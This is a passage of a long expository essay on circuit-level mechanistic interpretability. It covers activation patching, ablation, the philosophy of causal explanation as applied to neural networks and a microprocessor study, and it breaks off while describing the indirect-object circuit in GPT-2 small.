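# Causal correctness and explanatory adequacy in circuit-level mechanistic interpretability

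## Circuits, patching and the two claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Training sets a network's weights through many small adjustments on a large body of data, but nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers try to recover it. Much of their work concerns language models, which take a text and assign a probability to every possible next word. Much of it produces a *circuit*, a small graph of internal parts that, according to the researchers, carries out one particular behaviour. They support this claim with interventions, in which they change the parts while the network is running and observe what happens to the output.

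An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect even when the accompanying explanation is wrong. Researchers disagree about how far a successful experiment supports the explanation, and much of the disagreement depends on details of how the experiments work.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the language models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. At every token position a running vector, the *residual stream*, passes through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

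$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream on arrival and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has added its output. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Follow the sum back to the first layer and the stream is simply the original token vector plus everything that every part has added since. This additivity is what allows researchers to speak of one part's contribution at all.

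The attention part of a layer consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over the positions up to that point, uses them to mix information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Heads thus move information between positions. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It maps the stream to a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the list back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a *neuron*. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, or *logit*, for each possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

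Researchers can intervene on any of these, on a direction in the stream's vector space, or on a feature that a second model has learned to pick out. The word *component* covers all of them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the small language model GPT-2 picks the indirect object of a sentence. They treat the whole computation as a graph $M$, whose nodes are components and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit $C$ is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They note that their nodes, mostly attention heads, are coarser than those in earlier circuit work on features. Researchers therefore choose how finely to divide a model into components before they run any experiment.

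### Patching a run

Activation patching is the standard test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ almost only in the landmark. Here, the Colosseum prompt is clean and the Louvre prompt is corrupted.

1. In the clean run the researcher feeds in the Colosseum prompt and saves the network's internal activations.
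2. In the corrupted run she feeds in the Louvre prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run she feeds in the Louvre prompt again, overwrites one component with its saved Colosseum value, and lets all later layers recompute.
4. She compares the three outputs on a metric, commonly the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

She then repeats the third step for every component of interest. A common way to report the result is to rescale it:

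$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

If the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. A score of zero means the patch did not change the corrupted run's logit difference, and a score of one means it fully restored the clean value.

The metric can give a false positive. If a patch merely damages the network so that it favours neither city, the logit difference rises from −4 to 0 and the patch scores 0.5, though it has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this and advise checking the two logits separately. They still prefer logits to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

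The choice of corrupted prompt matters at least as much, because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Patching from the Louvre prompt locates the components that process the landmark, while patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate those that detect the language. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that handle the two politicians, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country, since they do the same thing in both runs.

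Patching can be done in two directions. *Denoising* puts clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, to test whether a component can restore the behaviour. *Noising* puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the behaviour survives without the component's clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of sufficiency and noising as a test of necessity, and stress that neither result implies the other. Suppose a component C feeds the output and depends on A and B. If C needs both (an AND gate), denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them (an OR gate), denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising just one leaves it intact.

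Their invented "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit shows how this affects a search. The network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer, L0H0, copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer, L1N42, responds to the mixture of the two and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component matters for this completion. The corrupted prompts are random English words.

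Noising finds three necessary parts: the output of the head, the output of the neuron, and the word vectors that feed them. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head alone brings "Nobel" to a position that still holds a random word, and restoring "Peace" alone leaves that position without "Nobel", so the neuron stays inactive in both cases. Restoring the neuron works because its saved value was computed from clean versions of everything before it. A late component can therefore score 1 while the upstream components it depends on score 0. In the extreme case, patching the entire residual stream after the last layer, at the final position, gives a score of 1 for any next-word behaviour.

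*Path patching* is a finer version that changes only what one component passes to another. In the Nobel circuit, denoising two paths ("Nobel" to the head and "Peace" to the neuron) is enough to restore the answer, while noising preserves the answer only if three paths are left untouched. Denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, while noising finds all of it.

### Ablation and the tests of a circuit

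Ablating a component removes its contribution by replacing its output with another value. *Zero ablation* uses zeros, *mean ablation* uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and *resample ablation* uses its output on another prompt, which is the same operation as noising.

The choice of substitute affects what an ablation removes. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a constant. They also found zero ablation noisy in practice. They instead used means over sentences containing three unrelated names. Such a mean preserves the information that a name appears at a given position, but not which name it is. A mean over the task's own sentences would also have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the network needs for the task, so the ablation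 would have removed too little.

Ablation also lets a researcher run a circuit. For a circuit $C$, Wang and colleagues define $C(x)$ as the output on input $x$ when they ablate everything outside $C$, and $F(C)$ as the resulting average logit difference. They then set three criteria.

- *Faithfulness*: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so the circuit alone does about as well as the whole model.
- *Completeness*: for every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small, so circuit and model also suffer alike when both lose the same parts.
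- *Minimality*: for every node $v$ in the circuit there is some set $K$ of other nodes whose removal makes $v$ matter, so that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

A toy case from Wang and colleagues shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which suffices for the task. $C_1$ alone is faithful, but it fails the completeness test. Removing $K = C_1$ from both the proposed circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, while the model still performs the task through $C_2$. The union of $C_1$ and $C_2$ is faithful, complete and minimal. It is minimal because each node in one circuit becomes necessary once the other circuit is removed. A circuit of twenty nodes has over a million subsets, too many to test exhaustively, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them.

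Barez and colleagues express much of this as two fractions. A set of components has a high necessity score if ablating it destroys most of the model's performance on the behaviour, and a high sufficiency score if most of the performance remains when everything else is ablated. They recommend comparing both scores with those of random sets of the same size.

A related test starts from an algorithm instead of a list of parts. For example, the hypothesis might be that a network adds three numbers by first computing $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$. On the input 1, 2, 3, the algorithm returns 6. Changing $S$ to 9, its value on the input 4, 5, 6, makes the algorithm return 12. The experimenter makes the matching swap in the activations she believes hold $S$ and checks whether the network also returns 12. This is an *interchange intervention*. Mechanically it is activation patching, and Heimersheim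 and Nanda list the two as names for one technique. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of such swaps on which the network and algorithm agree. If the two respond in matching ways to matching interventions, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. The test requires an *alignment map*, a function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables.

### Two claims

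A researcher who reports a circuit may be making either of two claims. *Causal correctness* is the claim that intervening on the circuit's parts changes the model's behaviour as the circuit graph predicts. *Explanatory adequacy* is the claim that the circuit consists of the right parts, described at the right level of detail, and that those parts do what the explanation says they do.

For the Nobel circuit, causal correctness means that corrupting L0H0 lowers the logit of "Prize" and restoring L1N42 raises it again. Explanatory adequacy also requires that L1N42 be a genuine unit of the computation rather than a fragment of a larger group that works together. The computation has to divide into heads and neurons rather than into whole layers or directions that cut across many neurons. The head has to be copying the previous word and the neuron detecting the combination, rather than either doing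 something else that happens to coincide with this on the prompts tested.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes a similar distinction between claims that a component or circuit supports a behaviour and claims that a separate high-level model explains the network. It places activation patching and many ablation studies in the first group. The word "faithfulness" is used for both kinds of claim. Wang and colleagues' criterion compares outputs, so it measures *behavioural faithfulness*. *Mechanistic faithfulness* requires the circuit to reach those outputs by the same computation as the original model, which a small $|F(M) - F(C)|$ does not establish.

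A positive patching result leaves the choice of parts open because a patch transfers every difference between the prompts that the component carries. The Colosseum and the Louvre differ in city, country, age and what people go there to see. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such correlated variables among the main risks of the method. It adds that a clean value may not fit the corrupted context around it, which puts the network in a state that ordinary inputs would not produce. It also notes that several circuits may implement the same behaviour.

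Patching also doesn't determine the right grain for an explanation, because the experiment can be run at any grain. A researcher can patch the whole residual stream at one position, an MLP output, a head, a single neuron or a learned feature. Each score measures the effect of the chosen unit, without comparing it to units she did not try. The final residual stream is the clearest example of a causally sufficient part that explains nothing, since patching it gives a perfect score on every task.

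Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In one, A affects the output C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. Path patching does distinguish them, so interventions can partly test the second claim, about what the parts do. They can also test what information a path carries. If the path from "Nobel" through the head carries only the identity of that word, then replacing its value with one from a prompt that keeps "Nobel" and changes the next word should make no difference. But each such test needs a hypothesis about what the path carries, which the graph does not supply.

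Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, object that researchers seldom acknowledge the step from one kind of claim to the other. They argue that a patching result identifies a mechanism only under three assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. They summarize this as "Validation is not identification." None of the ten well-known papers they examined had a section devoted to such assumptions. Five treated a validation score as causal support without further comment, and the two that distinguished validation from identification were both critiques of method.

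Lin and Liu acknowledge that ten hand-picked papers and one coder cannot show how common the fault is. Their follow-up on thirty papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where nobody would expect a section on assumptions. The logical point does not depend on how common the fault is, and careful practitioners already know it. Heimersheim and Nanda say that every patching result applies only to the prompts used to produce it, and that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest circuit.

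### Does noising show necessity?

Even causal correctness is unsettled, because claims about what patching can show vary widely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it supports "definitive causal claims", unlike methods that only read information off activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, hold that it identifies only a sufficient handle on the behaviour.

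Their argument uses the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which ranks questions by the evidence they need. Association concerns whether A goes with B, intervention concerns whether changing A changes B, and counterfactuals concern whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one level does not justify claims at the next. According to Joshi and colleagues, a patching study supports an interventional claim, that setting the components $S$ to some other value shifts the output on average over a set of prompts. The claim that the model would not have answered a particular prompt as it did without $S$ is counterfactual, and requires a model of what stays fixed when $S$ changes. Calling $S$ *the* mechanism is a further claim, because it requires ruling out other pathways.

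Joshi and colleagues disagree here with Heimersheim and Nanda, who read noising as showing that activations were necessary to maintain the behaviour. The disagreement is narrower than the vocabulary suggests. Joshi and colleagues themselves recommend running denoising and noising together as a practical step towards closing the gap. Counterfactuals are also unusually easy to test in a network. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a component ablated and measure the difference for that prompt. She can therefore report results for individual prompts instead of the usual averages.

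"Without $S$" might mean replacing its activations with zeros, a mean or the values from another prompt, and the result can depend on which is used. It also depends on whether later components are allowed to respond. Some networks contain backup heads that take over when another head fails; in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. A component that produced most of the effect in the normal run then looks minor under ablation. Joshi and colleagues are therefore right that a claim of necessity is incomplete until it specifies the replacement and what is held fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda's use of "necessary" is defensible as shorthand for necessity on these prompts and against this corruption.

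Loose wording is widespread. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. That figure depends on how they mapped verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto the levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy, and they present it as a pilot.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, puts part of the quarrel into algebra. In his simplified model a network decides between two answers by the sign of a score, and the score is a sum. On input $x$, component $i$ contributes $\beta_i \alpha_i(x)$, where $\alpha_i(x)$ is how active the component is and $\beta_i$ is the fixed weight with which it counts. Take a donor input $x_A$ with a positive score and a receiver $x_B$ with a negative one. Patching component $i$ from donor to receiver changes the receiver's score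 by

$$\beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)],$$

while deleting the component changes it by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B).$$

The effect of patching a component depends on the contrast between the two inputs, while the effect of deleting it depends on its absolute activation level at one of them, so neither effect bounds the other.

His construction needs only two components. Each has a weight of 1, with an activity of 1 on the donor and −½ on the receiver, and nothing else contributes.

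| Run | Score | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver, untouched | −½ − ½ = −1 | negative |
| Receiver, one component patched from the donor | 1 − ½ = +½ | positive |
| Receiver, one component deleted | 0 − ½ = −½ | negative |
| Donor, untouched | 1 + 1 = +2 | positive |
| Donor, one component patched from the receiver | −½ + 1 = +½ | positive |

Patching either component flips the receiver's decision but deleting either does not, so a researcher who only patches will report two decisive components, and one who only deletes will report none. In the last row, the same calculation shows that noising does not flip the donor's decision, just as it would not at an OR gate.

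The opposite mismatch is equally easy to construct. Suppose a component has an activity of −2 on both inputs and the receiver's score is again −1. Patching the component changes nothing because its activity is the same on both inputs, but deleting it raises the score to +1 and flips the answer. This example puts numbers on the Merkel and Biden case, in which the answer depends on a component that patching between those two prompts cannot detect. It also shows that "ablation" is too broad a term for the dispute over necessity, since the effect of resample ablation depends on how the component's activity differs between inputs, while the effect of zero ablation depends on its activity on a single input.

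The theorem is exact only for the simplified model. In a real transformer, removing a head also changes what the MLP in the same layer computes, and Khemais derives a correction term for that interaction. His experiments use small transformers trained on synthetic tasks. Across 39 ablations, the simplified model predicted the edited network less accurately when the interaction was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83). He also reports that a sharp cut-off he first saw in 14 of the ablations did not appear in the other 25.

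In the table's example, both components are active throughout and neither responds to the loss of the other, so there is no backup mechanism. The results still resemble those that researchers have attributed to self-repair elsewhere. When deleting a component leaves the behaviour intact, another active component may already have been supporting that behaviour, a dormant backup may have become active, or the deleted component may never have contributed. Deleting one component at a time does not distinguish between these possibilities.

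## The microprocessor experiment and what an explanation needs besides causes

Engineers understand every part of an early microprocessor, so researchers can use one to check what they learn by disabling parts one at a time. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to such a chip and asked whether the results came close to the account in an engineering textbook.

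### Three games and 3,510 transistors

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the chip that powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors. A simulator based on this map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording could therefore measure or alter any part of the simulated chip. Interpretability researchers have this kind of access to neural networks, but neuroscientists don't have it to brains.

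They used three video games as behaviours: Space Invaders (1978), Donkey Kong (1981) and Pitfall (1981). The simulator ran too slowly for anyone to play the games, so they simulated ten seconds of each one starting up.

Engineers understand how the chip runs a game. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off, carries it out and moves on to the next. One instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. An arithmetic unit adds them with a circuit of one-bit adders. Each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors, which act as switches. The program in memory distinguishes one game from another.

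Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| Only one game fails | 186 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but nothing turns on this.)

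A fault in any one of the 186 transistors in the last row stops one game and leaves the other two running. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as one step in an addition, and none of them is devoted to a game. Someone who did not know the chip could easily conclude that it has a Donkey Kong transistor, a description that Jonas and Kording consider and then call "grossly misleading". Presumably a fault stops only Donkey Kong when only that game's start-up code puts the faulty transistor into a state where the fault matters. Jonas and Kording doubt that a transistor's importance for one game would carry over to others.

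Methods that only observe the chip did no better. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though the five that Jonas and Kording display have no direct role in setting it. They also tested statistically whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. The test correctly linked the registers to the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some of the patterns closely followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory, which are real signals, but finding them does not reveal how the chip computes.

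A brain differs from a chip in many ways, as Jonas and Kording admit, and so does a language model. Jonas and Kording also say that disabling transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition, because starting a video game takes a great many. Patching comes closer to this, since two prompts that differ in one word isolate a much smaller piece of computation than starting a video game. The study therefore does not show that circuit research must fail, but it gives us a case where we know both the causal facts and the correct explanation, and can check a proposed standard of explanation against them.

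### What the interventions establish

The philosopher James Woodward gave an influential account of causal relevance in *Making Things Happen* (2003). As Craver, Glennan and Povich state it in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, a variable X is causally relevant to Y if and only if one can change Y by intervening to change X. The intervention must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. This account excludes variables that are only correlated with Y. For example, a falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, but forcing the needle down does not cause one.

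The transistor meets this standard, because the simulator directly changes only that transistor and Donkey Kong then fails to start. However, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistor by forcing its input high, which leaves it permanently on. This may cause damage that removing it would not. The experiment therefore shows that Donkey Kong cannot start with the transistor stuck on, but does not establish whether the game needs the transistor.

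Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, argue that many true claims of this form explain nothing. Suppose a brain region becomes active when people complete a memory from a partial cue, removing the region abolishes the ability, and stimulating it makes people report complete memories. The region may still play no part in completing memories. It may lie downstream of the part that completes them, the surgery may have caused swelling in nearby tissue, and the stimulation may have spread to neighbouring regions. Siegel and Craver conclude that Woodward's account, which he developed for causes and their effects, needs a supplement to cover the relation between a whole and its parts.

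### Proportionality and the choice of variables

In *Mental Causation* (1992), the philosopher Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things. Someone shows it a scarlet triangle, and it pecks. The triangle's being scarlet seems to have made the pigeon peck, but a crimson triangle would have worked as well. Yablo concludes that the redness is the better candidate for the cause, because a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, including what made the difference and leaving out what did not. "Scarlet" is too specific, and "coloured" would be too general, since the pigeon ignores blue.

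Suppose the jammed transistor sits in a one-bit adder. Jamming another transistor in the same adder might cause the same wrong sum and the same failure, just as crimson produces the same peck as scarlet. The game fails because the adder returns a wrong answer. The transistor is therefore too specific to satisfy proportionality, and the adder is the better unit of explanation.

It can do so only if the adder is among the candidates. Interventionist criteria apply to variables that somebody has already chosen, and Laura Franklin-Hall, in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's "Variables Problem"* (2016), objects that interventionism cannot by itself explain why higher-level variables make better explanations. Suppose the pigeon's trainer uses a colour variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. Pecking then follows the variable perfectly, and the pigeon's indifference between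 shades of red never shows up. The transistor variable in the chip experiment also has only two values, working and jammed. Each value goes with one outcome for Donkey Kong, so given this choice of variable, the transistor is a perfectly proportional cause.

One repair is to require that a variable's values cover all the possibilities. Scarlet versus cyan then fails because it omits crimson, and scarlet versus not scarlet fails because the pigeon also pecks at some things that are not scarlet. But requiring a perfect fit can favor a variable that is too inclusive. If tickling the pigeon also made it peck, "shown something red or tickled" would fit the pecking better than "shown something red". For the chip, the best-fitting variable would be "has some fault that stops Donkey Kong", which fits perfectly but doesn't explain why the game stops.

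Woodward accepts that the choice of variables needs standards of its own. One is that intervening on a variable should have a definite effect. Total cholesterol is the usual example of a variable that fails this standard. Two diets may raise it by the same amount but affect the heart differently, because one adds the harmful kind and the other adds the harmless kind. This standard counts against units that are too large, whereas the transistor is too small. An attention head that does two unrelated jobs would fail in the same way as total cholesterol.

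### Does the part belong to the mechanism?

Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) addresses the more basic question of whether a part belongs to a mechanism at all. Under his test, *mutual manipulability*, a part belongs to the mechanism for a system's activity if changing what the part does changes the activity, and changing the activity changes what the part does. Neuroscientists test the first condition by damaging or stimulating a neuron and observing the behaviour, and the second by eliciting the behaviour and recording from the neuron.

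A transistor passes the test if jamming it stops Donkey Kong and it switches differently when the chip starts the game. It should pass, because it is part of the machinery that runs Donkey Kong. But so are many other transistors, and so is the adder. The test shows whether a component is part of that machinery, but it doesn't show what level of detail an explanation should use.

Michael Baumgartner and his co-authors object that the top-down half of the test, as Craver stated it, requires an impossible experiment. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) restates the argument. Under Woodward's rule, an intervention on the whole may affect a part only through the whole. But a whole cannot change unless some of its parts change, so anything that changes the whole also changes some of its parts directly.

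In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Povich revised the test to meet this objection. They treat the activity as a process that runs from an input to an output, and they intervene on the input. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when someone taps its head. Three experimental results together show that a sensory neuron called ALML belongs to the mechanism:

- inhibiting the neuron while tapping the head prevents or alters the retreat;
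- stimulating the neuron directly produces the retreat;
- tapping the head makes the neuron fire as the worm retreats.

A *matching* condition also requires the neuron to do the same kind of thing, at overlapping strengths, across the experiments. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can make it fire fast enough to die, but no amount of brushing will raise the firing rate that far. Patching raises the same concern when a researcher inserts a value that no ordinary prompt would produce.

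The revised test is inconclusive for the transistor. Jamming the transistor interferes with its normal activity, so it counts as the inhibition experiment, but nobody can start a video game by operating one transistor. Failing the test proves nothing, because Craver and colleagues offer it as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. They give the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns. The bicycle cannot work without it, but pedalling does not change it and nobody can drive the bicycle by acting on it. A kidney also fails the test, because removing one does not change the concentration of the blood while the other compensates.

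Circuits can contain parts of both kinds. A backup head is like the spare kidney, and the components that patching between the Merkel and Biden prompts misses are like the bracket.

Baumgartner and Casini think this gives up too much. A test that never rules a part out cannot distinguish a good explanation from one padded with irrelevant parts, and Craver had wanted his original test to make that distinction. They also deny that the three experiments are sufficient. In their counterexample, a part, Φ, appears to connect an input to an output. A second route runs alongside it, and the links through Φ depend on background conditions.

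| Background | Does the input affect Φ? | Does Φ affect the output? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |

A researcher who runs the inhibition experiment in background 1, the stimulation experiment in background 2 and the recording experiment in background 3 will get all three results, with matching values of Φ. But the input does not influence the output through Φ in any background. Baumgartner and Casini would hold the background fixed, block the second route and check whether the input still affects the output.

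Running every experiment under the same conditions would expose this case, and Craver and colleagues could easily add that requirement. The requirement matters for circuits because the prompt sets the background conditions. A component may respond to a name in one set of prompts and affect the answer in another, without carrying the name to the answer in either.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding a machine that processes information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies them to neural networks. The *computational* level covers what the machine computes and why that is appropriate to compute. The *algorithmic* level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. The *implementation* level covers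 the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

At the computational level, the chip's arithmetic unit adds two numbers. At the algorithmic level, it represents them in binary, adds them digit by digit and carries. At the implementation level, certain transistors form the gates that do this. Calling something a Donkey Kong transistor connects a part at the implementation level directly to the behaviour of the whole machine, without mentioning any operation that the part helps to perform. By Marr's standard, this explanation is incomplete rather than false, and a list of all 186 transistors would be incomplete in the same way.

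Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a neural network's implementation level essentially known, since it consists of multiplications by weights that anyone with the model can read. The unknowns are at the two levels above it, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for *explanatory faithfulness*, a demanding form of mechanistic faithfulness in which the intermediate results an explanation predicts should match the network's activations layer by layer. A graph of heads and arrows without an account of what each head computes fails this standard for the same reason as the transistor explanation.

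Marr's levels are less useful for deciding how large the parts should be. An algorithm can be described in terms of one eight-bit adder or eight one-bit adders, and Marr's levels favour neither description.

### A scorecard for explanations

Philosophers of science have long compared theories by virtues such as simplicity and scope. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper, turn these virtues into a scorecard for interpretability methods. To qualify at all, an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step and make testable predictions. They then compare qualifying explanations by virtues from four philosophical traditions, including these:

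- *Accuracy* is the probability of the observed data given the explanation, and *fruitfulness* is the same quantity for data that nobody had when they devised it.
- *Simplicity* can mean few entities, a short description or a short program that generates the explanation. These measures may rank the same explanations differently.
- *Co-explanation* is success in accounting for several observations together, beyond success with each one separately. *Unification* is the corresponding property of what the explanation predicts in general.
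- An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit would improve its balance of accuracy against complexity.
- *Nomologicity* is appeal to general laws.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most of these a formula. For an explanation $E$ and observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, co-explanation is

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

Suppose that, under one explanation, jamming each of two transistors has an even chance of stopping the game, but the two belong to one gate, so either both will stop it or neither will. If both do, the numerator is 1/2, the denominator is 1/4 and the score is log 2. If the explanation treated the transistors as unrelated, the numerator and denominator would both be 1/4 and the score would be zero. These scores seem right, but the formula is less sound than the idea behind it. An explanation that predicts every result with certainty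 also scores zero, because the numerator and denominator are both 1. A full understanding of the chip would therefore get the same score as a memorised list of results.

Calling something a Donkey Kong transistor is a poor explanation by the informal versions of these standards. Such claims are accurate for the three games, but they are 186 unconnected facts and probably do not extend to new games. They are also easy to vary. If one of the transistors turned out to stop Asteroids as well, its discoverer could accommodate the result by renaming it the Donkey Kong and Asteroids transistor.

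Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade four kinds of method, including circuit analysis. Circuits do well on falsifiability and accuracy, because an intervention can refute a proposed circuit and researchers routinely check how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. They score poorly on unification, co-explanation and nomologicity, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and pay less attention to how circuits combine. An account of two related tasks gets no special credit for using the same parts in both, and there are few general laws about which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention one promising exception, the *induction head*, an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. There is evidence that models reuse these heads for many tasks.

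They find *compact proofs* the most promising method. It turns an explanation into a proof of a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation allows a higher bound, a shorter proof or both, so the method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. Nobody yet knows how to obtain informative bounds for much larger models.

The grades are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's judgements, on a three-point scale, of how well each method takes account of each virtue. They do not measure particular circuits, so the complaint about unification would not apply to a researcher who showed that several tasks share one circuit. The scorecard also assumes that explanations with these virtues are more likely to be true, which is uncertain for a trained network because it may have learned a patchwork of special rules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some models rely on collections of faulty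 rules of thumb, and an accurate account of such a model would be neither simple nor unified.

### Whether the right unit depends on the question

Some philosophers doubt that there is a best unit. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question and held that the right answer depends partly on which alternatives the questioner has in mind.

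Siegel and Craver show that whether a law explains something can depend on the question being asked. In their example, someone heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps to explain why the balloon popped, since it describes how heating a gas makes it expand. But the law cannot explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely. Explaining that requires describing the molecules. Craver and colleagues likewise hold that there is no such thing as the mechanism of a worm, only mechanisms for particular things that the worm does.

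On this view, the transistor is sometimes the right unit of explanation. Jonas and Kording discuss the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who argued that someone understands a system when they could fix a broken one. If a chip starts Pitfall and Space Invaders but not Donkey Kong, identifying the jammed transistor helps a repairer far more than explaining binary addition would.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead hold that a network's internal structure determines a single idealised explanation of its behaviour on a given range of inputs, which researchers should try to recover. The two positions are closer than they look, because choosing a question does not make every answer to it acceptable. For example, the repairer's answer is wrong as an account of how the chip runs Donkey Kong, whatever anyone's interests are.

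Whether heads, neurons or features give the best explanation depends on the question, which is a reason not to rank them in the abstract. An engineer who wants to suppress a behaviour may need only a component that reliably controls it. To predict what the model will do on unfamiliar prompts, she also needs to know what the component computes, which a successful ablation does not show.

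## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In 2022 Wang and colleagues published what was, to their knowledge, the largest attempt to trace a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, called the result the most studied circuit in any language model, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still uses it as the reference circuit. Later researchers revised the explanation of what several of its parts do, but the original interventions still give the results that Wang and colleagues reported.

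### The task and the 26 heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

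One simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop any name that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 heads carry out this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example, according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" |
| Previous token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
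| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
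| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Raise the logit of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

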